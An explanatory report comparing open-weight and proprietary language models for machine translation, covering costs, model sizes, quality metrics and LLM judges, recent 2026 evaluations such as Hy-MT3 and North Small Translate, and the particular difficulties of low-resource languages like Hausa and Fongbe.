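# Open-weight and proprietary language models for translation: cost, quality, access and adoption

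## The ways to obtain machine translation

Machine translation uses software to turn text in one human language into another. For decades developers built programs for that job alone. Most current systems are instead language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and translate when a user asks. Some are proprietary, which means their owners keep them on their own computers and sell access. Others are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them within the limits of a licence. An organisation's choice of model and where to run it largely determines what it pays for translation, who sees its text and whether it can work without an internet connection.

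### Four options for one clinic

A clinic in northern Nigeria might have patient leaflets in English and want them in Hausa. About 58 million people speak Hausa as a first language, most of them in Nigeria and Niger, and about another 36 million speak it as a second language.

The clinic could pay for a proprietary model through an API, which lets its software send the English text to the provider's computers and get the Hausa back. Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and general assistants such as OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models can all be used this way. The clinic needs only a laptop and an internet connection, and it pays by the amount of text. It also accepts the provider's terms, and the provider can change or withdraw the model.

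A hosted open-weight model works much the same way for the clinic, since a company runs the model on its own machines and sells access by API. But several companies can host the same model, so the clinic could change supplier, or later run the model itself, and keep most of what it had learned about the model's mistakes.

If the clinic runs an open model on its own server, it pays no fee per leaflet and the text need not leave the building, but someone has to buy or rent the server and maintain it. *AfriNLLB* (2026) describes small models that are candidates for this use. They translate 15 language pairs in both directions and cover ten African languages, including Hausa.

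The last of the four options is to run a model on a phone, and it is the only one that suits a health worker in a village with no signal and no computer. Cohere Labs, the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere, offers Tiny Aya, a model for more than 70 languages that is small enough to run on a phone and has a variant for Africa and West Asia. However, *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), which tested linguistic ability rather than translation, found Tiny Aya strongly skewed towards the languages with the most data.

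Before comparing prices, the clinic should check whether each model supports Hausa. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) lists the languages that four open models officially support. NLLB and Aya-101 include Hausa, but Llama 3.2 and X-ALMA do not. Hy-MT3, which the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2026 for 102 languages, does not officially support it either. A model may still produce some Hausa without official support, but that support matters a good deal. In *Hy-MT3*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested translation between English and 64 languages that the previous generation did not officially support. The smallest model of that generation scored 27 out of 100, while the new model of the same size, which added those languages, scored 77.

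### Parameters, tokens and kinds of model

A model's parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output for a given input. The more parameters a model has, the more memory it needs. At the usual 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, and at 4 bits the same model takes up 3.5 gigabytes.

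Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token. The memory required still depends on all the parameters, because any of them may be used, but the amount of calculation depends on the active ones. Zheng and colleagues estimate two operations per active parameter for each token the model writes. A 100-token translation therefore takes about 0.6 trillion operations with 3 billion active parameters, and about 5 trillion with 25 billion.

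The table gives the sizes of some open-weight models from 2025 and 2026. The memory figures are the parameter count multiplied by two bytes or half a byte, and a running model needs somewhat more memory.

| Model | Kind | Parameters, billions (active) | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | General | 675 (41) | 1,350 GB | 338 GB |
| North Small Translate | Translation-specialised | 218 (25) | 436 GB | 109 GB |
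| Gemma 4 31B | General | 31 (31) | 62 GB | 16 GB |
| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B | Translation-specialised | 30 (3) | 60 GB | 15 GB |
| Tiny Aya | General | 3.35 (3.35) | 6.7 GB | 1.7 GB |
| Hy-MT3-1.8B | Translation-specialised | 1.8 (1.8) | 3.6 GB | 0.9 GB |

Language models read and write text in tokens, which range from a single byte to a whole word, and most providers charge by the token. Developers derive the set of tokens from sample text that is usually mostly English, so a Hausa leaflet tends to take more tokens than its English original. This surplus, called the token premium, raises both the bill and the waiting time. Thinking mode, in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers, also raises both. It typically multiplies the computation several times, and sometimes more than tenfold.

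The older design for translation models is the encoder–decoder. The encoder reads the source sentence and turns it into numbers, and the decoder uses those numbers to write the translation one token at a time. NLLB-200, which the AfriNLLB models are based on, has this design. The user picks a source and a target language and gets a translation, but cannot ask for simpler words.

A general language model takes the instruction and the source text as one sequence and continues it. A clinic can therefore tell it to keep drug names in English, address the reader politely and write for someone who left school at twelve. At WMT26 (2026), the latest yearly Conference on Machine Translation, competing systems translate the same unseen texts, and the organisers count a failure to follow instructions as a translation error.

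Most translation-specialised models now start as general models that developers train further on translation. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairly clean comparison of the two kinds, because the specialised model it describes shares its foundation with Cohere's general model Command A+. On the WMT26 texts, the general model scored 76.5 out of 100 and the specialised one 83.6.

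### Open-weight, open-source and small

"Open-weight" means only that people can download a model's parameters. "Open-source" is a stricter term in software, where it means that anyone may use, change and share the work for any purpose, and has the materials to do so. For a language model, those materials would include the training code and at least a good account of the training data. AfriNLLB comes with its code and training data. Tiny Aya does not meet the stricter standard because Cohere Labs releases it under a licence that rules out commercial use, which could matter to a private clinic. Researchers use the two terms loosely, and *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, applies both to the same models.

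The labels "open-weight" and "proprietary" don't indicate a model's size. North Small Translate is open-weight, but despite its name it fills 436 gigabytes at 16 bits and needs a data-centre machine with several processors. WMT26 has a separate track for open-weight systems with a limit of 20 billion parameters, counting all the parameters in a mixture-of-experts model. Hy-MT3-30B-A3B is therefore too big for the track, although it has only 3 billion active parameters. Owners of proprietary models seldom publish their sizes. Proprietary systems need not be expensive, since companies sell light models and plain translation services for much less than their flagships.

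### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language has little digital text, and especially little translated text, for a model to learn from. The number of speakers does not reliably indicate whether a language is low-resource. Hy-MT3 and North Small Translate both support Icelandic, which has fewer than half a million speakers, but neither supports Hausa, which has more than 90 million.

In *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe*, Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues (2026) counted the publicly available data for Hausa and for Fongbe, a language of Benin with about 2 million speakers. They found roughly 7 million words of Hausa text, excluding large web crawls, and 170,000 words of Fongbe. Most of the Fongbe text is religious material from a website whose terms forbid its use for machine learning. But they found more translated sentence pairs for French and Fongbe (about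 195,000) than for English and Hausa (about 50,000), because some projects had set out to collect the French-Fongbe pairs. It therefore makes sense to assess the resources for a language pair, and not just for a single language.

Languages can be low-resource to different degrees. Adjovi and colleagues call Hausa mid-resource and Fongbe extremely low-resource. Earlier evaluations cited in *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026) found that language models write Hausa much better than most African languages, but often get the accents wrong or drop them in Fongbe. Those accents mark tone, which can change a word's meaning. For example, the syllable *kɔ* means "harvest" with a high tone and "build" with a low one.

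### How quality is scored

The oldest automatic scores measure how much a system's output overlaps with a reference, which is a person's translation of the same text. BLEU calculates the share of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the score if the output is too short. If the reference is "Do not take the tablets with milk", the output "Do not take the pills with milk" gets a BLEU of 49, while "Do not take the tablets with water" gets 81 even though the advice is wrong. Such errors in scoring partly cancel out over thousands of sentences, but BLEU is of little use to the clinic for judging a single leaflet. A related score, chrF, compares sequences of characters instead, which is fairer to languages whose words take many forms. It equals 5PR/(4P + R), where P is the share of the output's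 sequences that occur in the reference and R is the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

Trained metrics are neural networks that have learned from past human ratings to predict new ones. COMET usually gives a number between 0 and 1, which many papers multiply by 100, and higher is better. MetricX estimates how bad the errors are, from 0 (best) to 25 (worst). *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Finkelstein, Caswell and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's translation-specialised model with 27 billion parameters scored better on MetricX from English into German than the general model of the same size, with 1.19 against 1.63.

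An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score translations, often after listing their errors. The common methods, GEMBA and Tencent's TransRubric, score from 0 to 100, with higher being better, though one GEMBA variant starts at 0 for a perfect text and subtracts points for errors. The best judges now agree with human ratings more closely than the older metrics do. On a WMT26 measure of this agreement, where 1 would be perfect, Zheng and colleagues list the leading judges at about 0.83, chrF at 0.75 and a widely used version of COMET at 0.74. A judge built on the older model Llama 3.3 reached 0.70, so a judge's accuracy depends on the model behind it. As recently as 2025, Lavie and colleagues found in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that large models ranked whole systems well but did worse than reference-based metrics on single passages.

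The clinic's bigger worry is the language. When Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere used an LLM judge to guide part of their training, results got worse in a few low-resource languages, which they attribute to the judge's weakness in those languages. In languages that LLM judges handle well, the clinic need not use a proprietary model as the judge. Guttmann and colleagues found open models under 30 billion parameters highly competitive at ranking translation systems, and running such a model itself would let the clinic check its translations without sending them to anyone.

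Researchers judge other evaluation methods against human rating. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), the main WMT method since 2024, annotators mark each faulty stretch of text as a minor or major error and then give an overall score from 0 to 100, higher being better. The older Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) also sorts errors by type and adds up penalties, so a total closer to zero is better. Human rating takes a lot of work. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems in the WMT26 data. Annotators also disagree. When ten professionals scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English for Tencent, their scores for each translation had an average standard deviation of nearly 16 points.

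Human raters still catch problems that automatic scores miss. In both 2024 and 2025, the system that led the WMT automatic rankings did clearly less well with human raters. The organisers attribute the 2024 result to the leading system having used COMET to choose among its own candidate translations, when the ranking was also based on COMET.

### A short history

Paid translation APIs became common in the early 2010s, and for about a decade they were the obvious choice for anyone without a research team. In 2022 Meta released NLLB-200, an encoder–decoder model that anyone could download. It covered some 200 languages, including many that commercial services had ignored. General language models then overtook the dedicated systems. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's proprietary Claude 3.5 Sonnet won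 in nine of eleven language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) puts Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also proprietary, ahead in 14 pairs. Tencent had the best system in the 2025 size-limited track, and several open translation-specialised models followed in 2026: TranslateGemma in January, *Hy-MT2* (2026) in May, North Small Translate in September and Hy-MT3 in November. Some versions of Hy-MT2 take as little as 1.25 bits per parameter. In Tencent's own tests, the largest Hy-MT3 model came within four points of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on a 100-point scale.

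## How close open models come to proprietary ones

In November 2026, Tencent published a broad comparison of open and proprietary systems. It is the source of the four-point gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and the largest Hy-MT3 model, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card. On the WMT26 texts, the strongest open-weight model tested beat the strongest proprietary ones. Much smaller models did well in major languages but fell behind in others. Tencent had an interest in the outcome, and some of its figures are more reliable than others.

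### The Hy-MT3 evaluation

In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent scored 38 systems, counting a model run with and without thinking mode as two. They include three proprietary assistants in thinking mode: GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The rest are mostly large general models from Chinese developers, Google's Gemma 4 family, other translation-specialised models and four paid translation services. All the Hy-MT3 models ran without thinking mode.

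Tencent tested general translation on four sets of texts. Two come from FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in about 200 languages. The first covers 33 languages in every combination (1,056 directions), and the second covers 64 other languages to and from Chinese and English. The third set, from WMT26, consists of whole documents and covers 20 language pairs. The fourth pairs Mandarin with Cantonese, Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian and Kazakh, in both directions. Tencent's overall average weights the four sets equally, so the ten Mandarin directions count as much as the 1,056 FLORES-200 ones. Most readers will learn more from the separate scores.

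Tencent's main score, TransRubric, averages the scores of two LLM judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. Each judge compares a translation with the source and a reference. As a check, Tencent also calculated GEMBA scores with a third judge, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. An empty translation scores zero on both metrics.

| System | WMT26, TransRubric | WMT26, GEMBA | 64 languages with English, TransRubric | 64 languages with English, GEMBA |
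|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, thinking (open-weight) | 92.6 | 83.5 | 96.6 | 89.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, thinking (proprietary) | 89.5 | 81.7 | 93.8 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, thinking (proprietary) | 89.2 | 81.3 | 95.1 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, thinking (proprietary) | 87.1 | 79.2 | 94.1 | 89.4 |
| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B (open-weight) | 85.6 | 81.1 | 92.7 | 87.2 |
| Hy-MT3-7B (open-weight) | 81.7 | 79.8 | 90.4 | 85.4 |
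| Hy-MT3-1.8B (open-weight) | 70.6 | 70.4 | 77.4 | 74.1 |
| Microsoft Translator (proprietary) | 66.5 | 67.0 | 79.4 | 78.4 |

On these figures, an organisation that can run or rent a large open model loses little or no quality by using it instead of a proprietary one. The result for Hy-MT3-30B-A3B is more interesting for most users. Without writing out any reasoning, it trails GPT-6.1 Sol on WMT26 by 3.9 points under TransRubric and by 0.7 under GEMBA. Tencent did not test the three proprietary assistants with thinking turned off, so it is unclear from these scores how much of the gap comes from thinking.

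Microsoft Translator's low WMT26 score should be read with caution because many of the test's texts come with instructions about style, terms or format, most of which a conventional translation service cannot follow. On FLORES sentences, without such instructions, Microsoft scored 89.1 between English and the 31 older languages other than Chinese, against 94.8 for Hy-MT3-30B-A3B. That gap is about 6 points, compared with 19 on WMT26. Microsoft also beat Hy-MT3-1.8B on the 64 further languages, so a clinic that could only run this smallest model might do better with the paid service.

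### Small models lose most where data is scarce

FLORES uses the same sentences in every language, so it isolates the effect of language. Between English and the 31 older languages, the 1.8-billion-parameter Hy-MT3 model scores 6.6 points lower than the 30-billion-parameter one. For the 64 further languages, the gap is 15.3 points with English and 18 with Chinese. GEMBA scores follow the same pattern, with gaps of 4.8 and 13 points for the two English comparisons. The 7-billion-parameter model trails the largest by only 1.2 and 2.4 points on TransRubric.

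The effect is even stronger in Gemma 4, so it is unlikely to be specific to Tencent's training. Without thinking mode, Gemma's smallest version, E2B, scored 8.4 points below the 31B version on the older languages and 26.7 points below it on the 64 others. A plausible explanation is that all the languages share one set of parameters, and a small model has too few to handle the languages with little training text well.

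Quantization also lowers scores, but only the smallest model loses much. Storing Hy-MT3-7B or Hy-MT3-30B-A3B at about 4 bits per parameter lowered every score by less than half a point. Doing the same to the 1.8B model lowered its scores by 1.3 points on the older languages and 2.6 on the 64 others.

The 7B model at 4 bits is a much better choice than the 1.8B model at 16 bits. Both take roughly 4 gigabytes of memory, but on the 64 languages, paired with Chinese or English, the 7B model scored 89.2 and the 1.8B model scored 75.4. The 7B model does more calculation for each token, so it will be slower on the same machine.

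### How far to trust the scores

Tencent made both Hy-MT3 and TransRubric. It reports that TransRubric agreed with human ratings at least as well as any other method on WMT26 data, but that test used Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, and the scores in the table come from two other judges. Tencent tested those two on 651 pairs of translations between Chinese and English. They picked the same translation as a panel of experts 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing and an average of 55% for ten professional annotators. Averages over thousands of texts are more reliable than single comparisons, but a lead of about one point is still weak evidence that one model translates better.

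DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is both a judge and one of the models being judged, and a model may give higher scores to translations that resemble its own. In thinking mode, it comes first in Tencent's overall average, two points ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. Under GEMBA, which does not use it as a judge, it drops to fourth, behind Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi-K3.1-Pro. It still leads GPT-6.1 Sol on the WMT26 texts under GEMBA, but by 1.7 points instead of 3.1.

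Other rankings near the top also change between the two scores. Index-Translate-35B-A3B, another translation-specialised model, is four points behind Hy-MT3-30B-A3B on WMT26 under TransRubric and half a point ahead under GEMBA. Gemini 4 Argon falls below even Hy-MT3-7B. GEMBA's judge comes from OpenAI, so it is not neutral either. Both scores put Hy-MT3-1.8B about ten points below the 7B model, which is a safer finding than any ranking of the leaders.

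The choice of languages also helps Hy-MT3. Tencent left three of the 23 WMT26 pairs out of its average: English into Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi. Hy-MT3 does not support these small minority languages, but readers would particularly want to see scores for languages like them.

The 64 "lower-resource" languages are the ones Tencent added when it built Hy-MT3. They range from Swedish, Greek and Finnish, which have plenty of text, to Somali and Assamese, which have much less. Only five are African languages: Afrikaans, Amharic, Malagasy, Somali and Swahili. Hausa is not among them, so the clinic cannot use the group's average of 92.7 to estimate a score for Hausa. Studies of African languages also find much wider gaps.

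The references may also favor some systems. Tencent scored the WMT26 translations against references, and the instructions for WMT's evaluation task say that any WMT26 references are machine translations that people have corrected, or that software has selected and reviewed (WMT, 2026). A system whose wording happens to resemble the machine draft behind a reference could score higher as a result, and it is hard to know which systems did.

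Easy texts hide differences too. On FLORES sentences between English and the older languages, GPT-6.1 Sol leads Hy-MT3-30B-A3B by only 0.4 points, a tenth of its lead on WMT26. Kocmi and colleagues had people mark errors in one strong system's translations of two WMT test sets, in nine major languages. They found a major error in 15.8% of passages from 2024 and 24% of those from 2026. The newer texts seem harder, although the group of raters changed slightly and Korean had fewer major errors in the newer set. Two systems that both score 95 on an old test may still differ on the text a user needs to translate.

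Cohere's evaluation of North Small Translate also reports results on WMT26, but with a different judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, and no reference translations. It has its own conflict of interest, as Cohere discloses, because its lead author, Kocmi, also organises the WMT task. The evaluation omits the GPT, Gemini and Claude models but includes two services missing from Tencent's tests.

North Small Translate scored 83.6 there, compared with 81.4 for the newest system from the translation company DeepL, 79.5 for Gemma 4 31B and 68.2 for Google Translate. DeepL was slightly ahead of North Small Translate in European languages, while Gemma led in Middle Eastern and Asian languages. On the older WMT24++ texts, which Cohere scored with a trained metric, Google Translate scored 80.8, slightly higher than North Small Translate. So in both Cohere's and Tencent's results, the paid services look much weaker on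 new texts with instructions than on plain ones.

### What human raters found

*WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) places one proprietary model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, behind another, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won the 2025 WMT human evaluation. The conventional services, Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex, scored below the large language models on every task. These results are more than a year old and predate all the open models in the table above.

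WMT (2026) planned a larger test with human raters for 2026. Automatic scores would no longer decide which systems the raters evaluated, and raters would compare competing translations of the same text in a contrastive evaluation. The official ranking appears in *Findings of the WMT26 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, which is listed in the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page.

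That ranking cannot show whether Hy-MT3 or GPT-6.1 Sol is better, because competitors had to submit their translations by 2 July 2026, before either model came out. The organisers also planned to include fewer proprietary models than before, except in a few language pairs. The ranking is more useful for comparing systems that existed in June and for checking how closely an LLM judge's ranking matches that of human judges.

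*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes one such judge, which ranked the actual entries across 21 language pairs. GPT-5.5 consistently ranked near the top, along with two competition systems, Wayfinder (which combines the output of several models) and Lumen. Small, general-purpose open-weight models, such as GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.5-9B, ranked near the bottom.

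The judge also gave machine translations that people had corrected an average rank of 1.3, the best of all, while translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected translations may simply be more polished. But the judge may also rank text higher when it stays close to the structure of the source, as machine output tends to, and rank a human translator's freer choices lower. If other LLM judges have the same bias, a high score from one of them is weaker evidence that a translation reads well.

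Tencent had people rate Hy-MT3's translations for one kind of text, video games. Raters gave Hy-MT3-30B-A3B 89.6 out of 100, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 88.7 and GPT-5.5 88.6. Hy-MT3 got a game term wrong in 0.08% of samples and Gemini in 0.54%. The team behind the game *Honor of Kings* helped supply the training data and design the test, and the proprietary models were older than the ones in the table. The result still suggests that an open model with the right training data can match a much larger general one on a narrow task.

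### How small models caught up

The three Hy-MT2 models of May 2026 scored 73, 66.3 and 53.6 on the WMT26 texts, from largest to smallest. Six months later, their successors of the same sizes scored 85.6, 81.7 and 70.6. On 5,000 samples of real-world text, TransRubric found omissions or additions in 21.2% of the largest Hy-MT2 model's translations and in 5.5% of its successor's. The share with at least one mistranslation fell from 56% to 31.8%.

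*Hy-MT3* contains almost nothing about how Tencent trained the models, but other developers have described their methods. Finkelstein and colleagues at Google set out a fairly simple recipe for TranslateGemma:

1. Google's proprietary Gemini models translate a large amount of text. An automatic scorer helps to select good translations.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, a smaller open model, Gemma 3, learns to reproduce those translations and some that people wrote.
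3. In reinforcement learning, the model writes translations of its own and several automatic scorers rate them. Training then makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely.

They tested the result on WMT24++, which has English texts to translate into 55 languages and dialects. On MetricX, where lower is better, the 4B model improved from 6.97 to 5.32, the 12B model from 4.86 to 3.60 and the 27B model from 4.04 to 3.09. The specialised 12B model thus beat the general 27B model. Training also used a version of MetricX as one of its scorers, so these results probably overstate the improvement somewhat.

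North Small Translate is much larger, and Cohere describes its training in more detail. Cohere found that after a first round of training, the model already translated more than 90% of the training documents without a major error, so more training on similar documents would have taught it little. It therefore discarded the easy documents and kept those where the model made major errors or did worse than a human reference translation.

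The best available model for each target language translated the remaining documents. A judge scored the translations, and only those above 70 out of 100 went into the training set. Fine-tuning on this set raised the model's average score on WMT25 texts across 14 languages from 71.3 to 76.2.

In the next step, the model translated each document, a second model marked the errors, and a third corrected them. The second and third models repeated this until no major errors remained or they had tried ten times. The model was then trained on the pairs of flawed and corrected translations using direct preference optimization, which makes the better version more likely and the worse one less likely. This brought the score to 80.1.

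Reinforcement learning with an LLM judge left the average almost unchanged at 80. Accuracy improved overall, but a few low-resource languages got worse. A final, light round of training on preference pairs targeted those languages and a few other weaknesses, and raised the average to 81.8. Cohere used human translations for training only in the first round, and nearly all the progress after that came from text that models had written, graded or corrected.

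These methods depend on having a stronger model to learn from. For TranslateGemma, that was a proprietary model that Google owns and could use freely. Kocmi and colleagues do not name most of the models they used to translate, judge and correct. Part of the quality of open translation models therefore comes from stronger models, and a developer without access to one could not easily repeat the results. The dependence matters most for low-resource languages. If the stronger model writes poor Fongbe, the smaller model will learn its mistakes, and an automatic scorer that handles the language poorly may not catch them.

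### Where larger models still lead

Size helps most with texts that require subject knowledge. On HardMTBench, which consists of long, specialised passages in Chinese and English, Hy-MT3-30B-A3B scored 88.9. Alibaba's much larger Qwen3.8-Max scored 92.3 without thinking mode, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3 with thinking mode. The 7B and 1.8B models scored only 83.9 and 76.4. Tencent says this is because a larger model has more room to store facts about the world. A translator needs such facts to recognise a rare drug or a legal doctrine.

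Everyday medical text seems less demanding. On 500 medical samples from Tencent's real-world set, Hy-MT3-30B-A3B scored 92.3, GPT-6.1 Sol 93.3 and the 1.8B model 85.4. A patient leaflet is probably closer to this material than to HardMTBench, but the scores are averages and don't show how well the models translate Hausa.

Smaller models also have trouble following several instructions at once, such as keeping a text's web formatting, using a glossary and addressing the reader formally. On tasks with one such constraint, Hy-MT3-30B-A3B scored 91, slightly above GPT-6.1 Sol. With several, it fell to 79.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol to 84.8, while the 1.8B model scored 55.6. Claude Opus 5.5, though proprietary, scored 75.5, below Hy-MT3-30B-A3B. The conventional translation services do worse with glossaries. In Cohere's terminology tests, Gemma 4 31B used the required term 92% of the time, compared with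 48% for DeepL and 38% for Google Translate.

DeepL had a clear lead on long documents. Cohere gave each system about 9,900 words of English in a single request and asked for translations into nine languages. DeepL scored 56.5, North Small Translate 48.9 and most other open models around 20. Kocmi and colleagues note that DeepL may split the text before translating it, which they cannot check from outside. Anyone running an open model can also split the text, though the translated parts may be less consistent with each other.

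Thinking mode brings the largest gains, and open models benefit from it too. It raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 83.7 to 92.6 on the WMT26 texts and Gemma 4 31B from 80 to 84.1. The gains were smaller on GEMBA, at 4.3 and 2.5 points. The two smallest Gemma models gained less than three points each under TransRubric, so thinking mode does not bring phone-sized models up to the level of large ones.

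Tencent estimates that Hy-MT3-30B-A3B needs less than one trillion operations for an average test text, and that Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3.1-Pro need more than 30 times as many even without thinking. If thinking multiplies their output by five, they need more than 150 times as many. At that level of computation, Qwen3.8-Max scores 91.3 on WMT26, compared with 85.6 for Hy-MT3-30B-A3B. The estimate counts only the tokens a model writes and leaves out the computation needed to read the source, so the true ratio will vary with the length of the text.

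As a cheaper substitute, Cohere had North Small Translate write a draft, mark its errors and then correct them. The three passes raised its WMT26 score from 83.6 to 84.4, but its use of required terms fell from 89.7% to 87.9%.

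## Quality in languages with little training data

Most of the 64 languages that Tencent added to Hy-MT3 have more text available than Hausa, let alone Fongbe. For languages with less text, translation scores are lower and differ more between systems. Among general models used without further training, proprietary ones score highest, but even the best often translate poorly. Small open models can match or outperform them after developers train the small models on several thousand to a hundred thousand translated sentences. For many languages, no tested system yet produces usable translations.

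### Few examples and poorly fitting tokens

The effect of scarce data is easiest to see when the output language stays the same. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) tested open models on BOUQuET, a collection of texts in 275 languages that they built at Meta. They scored the translations with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words and word pairs. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scored 65.3 when translating into English from languages with plenty of translated text, 51.3 from languages with a moderate amount, 34.8 from low-resource languages, and 27.4 from very low-resource ones.

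Tokenization adds to the problem. A model's vocabulary of tokens is built from sample text, and if that text contains little Khmer, few tokens match Khmer words. The tokenizer then splits those words into short fragments or single bytes. The model has to predict more tokens correctly to write each word, and it has seen each fragment in few contexts.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, measured the share of a model's vocabulary that a language uses, which they call the token activation rate. They converted 3,000 sentences in a language into the model's tokens, counted the distinct tokens and divided by the size of the vocabulary. The Arabic sentences used 2,469 of the 151,669 tokens in the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, a rate of 1.63%.

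They then compared these rates with translation scores in 22 language pairs. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had notably low rates in nearly every model, and scores were lower for pairs that included them. The correlation between a pair's combined rate and its COMET score ranged from 0.32 to 0.72 across models, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

The rate also reflects how much training text a language had, so this result does not prove that poor tokens cause bad translations. For two models whose developers published their mix of languages, ten languages ranked in roughly the same order by this rate as by their share of the training text (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.67). A better vocabulary alone might therefore achieve little. The study also covers no language from sub-Saharan Africa. Hausa is mostly written in Latin letters, so Hausa text probably uses many tokens that suit English or French,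 and its rate could look good even in a model that handles Hausa poorly.

In many of the models, translation scores were lower for pairs of languages whose grammars differed more. Chinese into French, for example, scored clearly lower than French into Italian, although all three languages have plenty of text. Data and tokens therefore don't fully explain the differences in quality.

Thinking mode does not reliably improve translation in low-resource languages. The reasoning models that Qian and Scherrer tested tended to write more reasoning when the output language had a low activation rate, which further raises the cost of translating into these languages. With Qwen3-4B, language pairs that got more reasoning also tended to gain more over the ordinary version of the model, but with DeepSeek-V3.2 there was a strong tendency for them to gain less. Anyone who pays for thinking mode in a low-resource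 language should first compare its translations with ones made without it.

### Reading a language is easier than writing it

The clinic's leaflets have to be translated from English into Hausa, which is harder for a model than translating from Hausa into English. To translate into English, a model has to recognise enough of the Hausa to recover the meaning, and can then rely on its good English. To translate into Hausa, it has to produce the right words with the right spelling and grammar, which takes more than a vague familiarity with the language.

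The table gives chrF++ scores from BOUQuET. OMT-LLaMA and OMT-NLLB are the models that Alastruey and colleagues built.

| System | High-resource into English | Low-resource into English | English into high-resource | English into low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMT-LLaMA 8B | 65.1 | 38.7 | 60.7 | 30.8 |
| OMT-NLLB 3B | 64.0 | 37.4 | 61.1 | 27.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6 | 33.6 | 63.6 | 26.0 |
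| NLLB-200 3B | 61.5 | 32.1 | 62.9 | 24.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.3 | 34.8 | 62.6 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.0 | 33.3 | 60.2 | 23.7 |
| Tower+ 72B | 66.5 | 31.7 | 58.9 | 15.2 |

As training data become scarce, every system's quality falls more when translating into a language than out of it. Scores for different output languages are not strictly comparable, because chrF++ tends to be lower for some languages than for others, even when the translations are equally good. Proprietary models show a similar pattern. *Leveraging the Cross-Domain & Cross-Linguistic Corpus for Low Resource NMT* (Singh, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) tested translation to and from Bhili, which about 13 million people in India speak. Even with ten example translations in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 45.2 from Bhili into English and 27.1 from English into Bhili.

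Models sometimes write in the wrong language. Alastruey and colleagues saw this tendency in all the models they tested, and found that automatic scores often don't reflect the error, even when the output is compared with a correct reference translation. They therefore multiplied most of their scores by a language-identification program's confidence that the output was in the requested language. A clinic whose staff cannot read the output language would need a similar check.

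OMT-NLLB and OMT-LLaMA differ in how many languages they can translate from and into. OMT-NLLB is an encoder–decoder model. Its encoder represents sentences with the same meaning by similar numbers in any language, so the decoder can translate from languages for which it had no translated examples. The model can translate from almost any language, but into only about 250. OMT-LLaMA is built like a general language model and comes in sizes from 1 to 8 billion parameters. It can translate from and into around 1,000 languages and can use example translations in the prompt.

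OMT-NLLB translates better from the languages with the least data and into many better-resourced languages, while OMT-LLaMA translates better into low-resource ones. Alastruey and colleagues cannot say how much of this difference comes from the models' designs, because the models also differ in their training tasks and in the balance of languages in their data.

### Models used as they come

*Nsanku* (Moore, Owusu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 general models, without extra training or examples, on 43 Ghanaian languages paired with English, using 200 sentences per language. Its main score is the average of BLEU and chrF.

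Three proprietary models scored highest: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (26.9), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (24.9) and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (23.2). The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi-K2, scored 20.9, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 19.3. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, scored lowest, at 12.

The size of the proprietary models' lead depends on the measure. Most of the six-point gap between Gemini and Kimi-K2 comes from BLEU, where Gemini scored 24.6 and Kimi-K2 16.5. On chrF, Gemini leads by 3.9 points, and Kimi-K2 is level with GPT-4.1.

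Moore and colleagues also compared each model's average with how much its scores varied between languages, and no model was both strong and consistent. The three leaders were strong but uneven, so a good average over 43 languages is a poor guide to how well a model translates any one of them. Several weak models were more consistent, but a model that does badly in every language has little room to vary.

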